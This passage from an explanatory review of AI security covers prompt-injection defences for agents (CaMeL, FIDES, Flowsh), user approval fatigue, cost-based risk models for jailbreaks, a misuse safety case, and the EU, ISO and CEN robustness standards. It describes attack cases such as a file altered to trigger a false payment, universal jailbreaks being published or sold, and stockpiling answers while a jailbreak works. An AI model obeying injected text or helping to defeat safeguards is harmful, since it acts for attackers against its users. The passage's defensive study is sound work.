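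| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

For example, an assistant might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included in the email, but it cannot make the assistant send other files.

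Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyzed ten applications on paper and did not measure attack success. They show that a fixed plan may be too weak a defense if its tools are powerful. An assistant committed to only two commands, one to find files and one to move them, could still find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### When the next step depends on untrusted data

An agent cannot plan some tasks without reading untrusted text. If a user asks it to complete today's to-do list, it has to read the list to know which tools it needs. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, as dependent on data in this way.

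One solution is to show the planner very little information. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer just "yes" or "no", and the planner can use that answer to choose its next step. An injected instruction can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry a new command. The attacker could still cause a false calendar event, because the quarantined model also supplies the event's details.

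*Twin Agent* (2026) lets somewhat more information through. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent that can act. This design preserved much of the original agent's usefulness and made attacks succeed far less often, but it has no formal guarantee, since even a short hint might contain a harmful instruction.

Another option is endorsement, in which someone explicitly declares a piece of untrusted data acceptable for a particular use. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can write endorsements into its program before it sees any outside data. The agent's information tracking has a machine-checked proof. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

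Both successful attacks involved a request to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Tracking where data came from cannot prevent this, because genuine and false instructions come from the same file. Without endorsement, the system blocked the attack, but it could not have made a genuine payment either.

A planner can also write a plan that offers little protection. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. The agent was still following its plan, but without policy checks, an attacker who wrote the file would have almost complete control.

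### Who writes the policies?

*AutoDojo* notes that these defences need a clean specification of the agent's intended actions, though they don't have to recognise an injection. Writing one is easier for a tool that sends email than for one that clicks on a screen. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log a user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. They therefore ran their computer-use agent without policies. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

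*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security without requiring a separate policy for each task on what the agent may release. The definition compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what the reference agent would also reveal. A reply to a meeting request that discloses when the user is free would pass, because the task requires it. The definition also accepts anything a badly written plan would disclose without an attack.

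### Tired users and fewer approvals

Many current products instead ask the user to approve an agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot in a code editor, which can read data on its own but needs approval for other tool calls. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports that today's coding agents rely mainly on such approvals, from users or AI models, and on sandboxes, which restrict the files and websites a program can reach. According to Anthropic, which the paper cites, users approve about 93% of permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But a user who has approved dozens of harmless commands may approve a malicious one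 too.

Labels can reduce the number of requests by identifying actions that don't need approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
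| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the policies and chooses actions meant to comply with them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, so if an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email instead of ten separate actions. This saves effort but makes one careless approval more dangerous. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would always decide correctly and did not test real users.

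The count also changes how large the loss of usefulness appears. Benchmarks usually compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that may take any action. If the unprotected agent has to ask for approval before each consequential action, as many products require, it completes far fewer tasks on its own than the protected one.

Kim and colleagues extended labels to the command line, where a short command can start programs whose effects nobody can reliably predict. Their system, Flowsh, runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it reads and which servers it contacts. Flowsh holds back file changes until the command finishes, then applies them automatically if the policy allows all of them. If any change breaks the policy, Flowsh asks the user to approve or reject all the changes together. Network requests cannot be undone, so Flowsh checks them before sending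 them.

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office-type task than a permissive sandbox that required approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer. But it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer of the office-type tasks and 9.7 points fewer of the Terminal-Bench tasks. In a separate test with no approvals, none of 19 prompt injection attacks succeeded, even when Kim and colleagues let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection.

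## How does a robustness figure inform a judgement about risk?

Attack success rates, jailbreak costs and certified radii describe how hard a system is to attack. Risk also depends on how many people try, what they can spend, how quickly the company notices them and how much harm a success does. For a group of similar attackers,

expected harm = number of attackers × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of going unnoticed for long enough × chance of then causing harm × harm per success.

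A robustness test mainly informs the second factor. The other factors require other evidence, and they can differ between two products with identical safeguards.

### A thousand attackers

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 would-be attackers will spend up to $100, 90 up to $1,000 and 10 up to $20,000. A safeguard that costs $300 to defeat leaves 100 people willing to pay that much, and one that costs $15,000 leaves 10.

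How many people a safeguard deters depends on the attackers' budgets as well as on how much it costs to break. Suppose 90 attackers can each spend between $900 and $1,100, and none has a budget between $300 and $900. Raising the cost from $300 to $900 would deter nobody, but a further rise to $1,100 would deter all 90. An evaluator who knows only that the cost has tripled can't tell whether the risk has changed.

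Harm may also fall by less than the number of attackers, because people who can spend $20,000 probably have more skill and patience too. Suppose 20% of those ten would cause serious harm once they had the model's help, compared with 1% of everyone else:

| Situation | Attackers who get the model's help | Expected harmful successes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard costs $300 to defeat | 100 | 2.9 |
| Safeguard costs $15,000 to defeat | 10 | 2.0 |
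| Same safeguard, but one attacker publishes a jailbreak | 1,000 | 11.9 |

The more expensive safeguard cuts the number of attackers by 90% but the expected harm by only 31%. If the company caught half of all attackers before they finished, every figure in the last column would halve.

A single cost figure also leaves out luck. FAR.AI's cost estimates, for example, are averages over a random search, and some attackers succeed early. If every dollar buys the same small chance of success and the average cost is $15,000, someone with $1,000 has about a 6% chance of finding a jailbreak. On average, about 19 of the 1,000 attackers would succeed, rather than 10, and 12 of those 19 would have budgets of $1,000 or less.

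The last row of the table shows a bigger problem with the calculation, which treats attackers as separate even though anyone can copy a universal jailbreak. If each of the ten attackers who can pay $15,000 has a 10% chance of publishing theirs, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. An attacker could also sell the jailbreak, and 300 buyers at $50 each would cover the cost. Once it is published or sold, the safeguard costs almost nothing to defeat, and the risk depends on how quickly the company finds the jailbreak and blocks it.

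### A safety case for safeguards

Engineers in other fields combine this kind of evidence in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument can rest on a model's inability to give dangerous help, but once the model gains that ability, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

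Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such an argument for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
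2. A red team, people with an incentive to break the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records each member's progress against the time spent, and grades answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).
3. The developer tests account bans separately. Nobody loses access during the main test, but each would-be ban adds to the member's recorded time. A second team measures how much to add by trying to get around the identity checks.
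4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. An "uplift model" turns E(r) into an estimate of harm.

The uplift model calculates the annual risk R as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (In the paper's formula for the case with no assistant, p is the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This appears to be a misprint.)

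Safeguards affect the result by delaying the attacker. If a novice makes Q useful requests per day, then r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant and r/Q + E(r) days with a protected one:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers, can use two a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. That takes 30 days without safeguards. If each answer also takes a day of jailbreaking, it takes 90 days. These are invented results for 100 attempts a year:

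| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| Protected assistant | 90 | 10 | 1 |

The unprotected assistant adds 3.9 expected successes a year and the protected one adds 0.9. Whether 0.9 is acceptable depends on the damage per success and on a risk threshold that the developer has to choose.

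The argument also covers the period after release, when the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. If the estimate shows that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, but they tested it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

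### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. Some assumptions are harder to make conservative than others.

The inputs unrelated to robustness may be the least certain. If 20 attempts in the table lasted 90 days instead of 10, the protected assistant would add 1.9 successes instead of 0.9, even with the same red-team results. With five times as many attempts, every figure for expected successes would be five times as large. The example safety case relies only on expert assessment to support its claim that these inputs are conservative. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and they warn that too much caution would lead to false alarms.

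The uplift model also assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of answers per day. This makes daily repairs look effective, since a jailbreak that lasts one day yields only one day's worth of help. But an attacker could ask all 60 questions on the day a jailbreak works and use the answers over the following month. Stockpiling has limits because some later questions will depend on earlier results, but restricting access afterwards would not remove answers the attacker has already saved.

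The simulation's three-month margin has a similar weakness. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month to respond starts only when an evaluation detects the danger. The developer therefore has about two months to notice a jailbreak that its finder may be keeping private. The margin also depends on the type of harm. Clymer and colleagues concede that their approach is hard to justify if a few requests or a few days are enough to cause serious damage.

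The argument is weakest when jailbreaks are shared. Clymer and colleagues require red-team members to be more skilled on average than individual novices, but a shared jailbreak needs only one skilled finder, who may not be a novice or want to cause harm. For example, experts outside Anthropic's testing programme found universal jailbreaks in a version of its classifiers that had survived the official test. The simulation does include a shared jailbreak, but it assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. In the earlier example, most of the 1,000 attackers would act only if defeating the safeguard became easy, so publishing a jailbreak would increase the number of attempts.

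These weaknesses make the final number unreliable as a forecast. The uplift model is more useful for finding which inputs change the decision. If the estimated risk stays below the threshold even with ten times as many attempts and a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for two months, the case that the risk is acceptable is fairly strong. If small changes to the inputs push the risk over the threshold, more red-teaming may help less than faster detection or better estimates of who the attackers are.

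### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act similarly leaves developers to judge what level of robustness is appropriate. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Developers must address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, with measures that suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". The article sets no minimum robust accuracy, perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

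These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the postponed start dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

If the law required a score of 70% at 8/255, the requirement would not apply to a system that reads text, and developers could tune their models to the test. But the word "appropriate" gives a company little help in deciding when to stop testing. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and intended their analysis to inform the standards and benchmarks that would supply the details.

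### International standards for neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, from two international standards organisations. It has three parts, at different stages:

- **Part 1**, from ISO (2021), is a technical report that gives an overview of methods.
- **Part 2**, from ISO (2023), is a published standard on formal verification. The evaluator has to state which inputs a proof covers and which property it establishes. For tests of how much an output varies, the evaluator also has to state the threshold.
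- **Part 3**, on statistical methods, is a draft. ISO lists it as still under development, although voting on the draft has closed.

The draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing, but it gives no values. Under one of its methods, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the chosen threshold. Two companies could test the same network, choose maximum drops of 10 and 40 percentage points, and reach opposite conclusions. Setting the threshold in advance at least stops a company from choosing one to fit its results.

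The draft's advice on adversarial attacks is thin. One short clause recommends measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change and lists the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as possible attacks. It does not require an adaptive attack, so a defence that hides its gradients could get an excellent score. Networks also often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence, yet the draft suggests that confident predictions indicate robustness.

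### European security standards

European standards matter more for the AI Act because some can become harmonised standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The standard meant for attacks on AI systems, *prEN 18282* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is still a draft. It covers the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The German standards body, DIN (2026), lists a public enquiry on the draft that ran until 15 July. The draft goes further than the Act, with separate clauses on choosing relevant attacks, what the attacker knows, red-team tests and acceptance criteria. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. However, it makes the appropriate level of security depend on a system's purpose and context, which would be hard to reconcile with one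 pass mark for every system. Developers may replace techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" if they justify the alternatives, and the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a Spanish trade report from Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026. Such a standard governs how a company organises its work, so it cannot replace a test of how well a model resists attack.

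CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the AI standards by letting a draft skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could keep weaknesses that reviewers already pointed out. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are written.

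A separate European standard, EN 304 223, is already available. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes it as a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI. This baseline helps buyers check that a supplier has taken basic precautions, but they would still need test results to judge how much effort an attack takes.

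### GARD and its test tools

Governments have also paid for research into better measurements and defences. In 2019 the US agency DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* criticises common evaluations for relying on simplistic measures that may have little to do with security. The programme therefore set out to test defences in realistic scenarios, and to develop theory and defences that work against broad classes of attack.

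Its clearest public results are shared tools, which DARPA (2021) released in December 2021:

- Armory is a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, which researchers can alter.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences. It began outside GARD, and the programme extended it.
- APRICOT is a dataset for testing whether physical patches fool systems that detect objects.
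- Google's self-study repository contains defences with known flaws, so that researchers can practise breaking them.

The tools make tests easier to repeat, which leaves less excuse for a weak test. A risk estimate also requires information the tools do not provide, such as how many people would attack a particular system.

GARD also funded new defences. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, a DARPA official called them state of the art and said the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending. "State of the art" is a modest claim, because the best image classifiers still fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The programme did not produce a general guarantee against deception, despite its name.

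### RSML and the limits of proof

Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, the Cyberagentur, is running a more ambitious programme, *Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML)*. The agency wants robustness to be an "inherent quality dimension" of a system, in addition to risk management and adversarial training. In its call for tenders of the same name, it asks whether and how developers can demonstrate robustness for particular applications, and what the limits of verifiability are. The work ranges from basic research to laboratory prototypes.

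RSML, announced in 2023, is a five-year competition with €25 million in federal funding. It covers data quality, formal verification, combinations of neural networks with symbolic rules, secure integration into larger systems, and checks throughout a system's life. The agency evaluates the competing teams after each phase and can drop some. It plans to test the winning approach in a realistic environment.

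The three remaining consortia moved on to the fourth phase in January 2026, after a year of work on data security, according to Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* (2026). One had built a modular toolkit with new metrics for developing reliable systems. Another had explored AI agents that attack and defend a system in turn to expose its weaknesses. The third had created a verification framework with detailed threat models and a central operations centre. The announcement gives no measurements of how much any of these improved robustness, so they count as progress in methods but not yet as evidence of safer systems.

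The fourth phase aims to protect the training process from manipulation, including poisoned data. Even if it succeeds, a model trained on clean data can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples and jailbreaks, so the later work on verification and secure integration will matter at least as much. Cyberagentur's *Robust and Secure Machine Learning for Security and Defense-Relevant Systems (RSML)* calls it uncertain whether, and to what extent, researchers can solve the fundamental security problems of machine learning.
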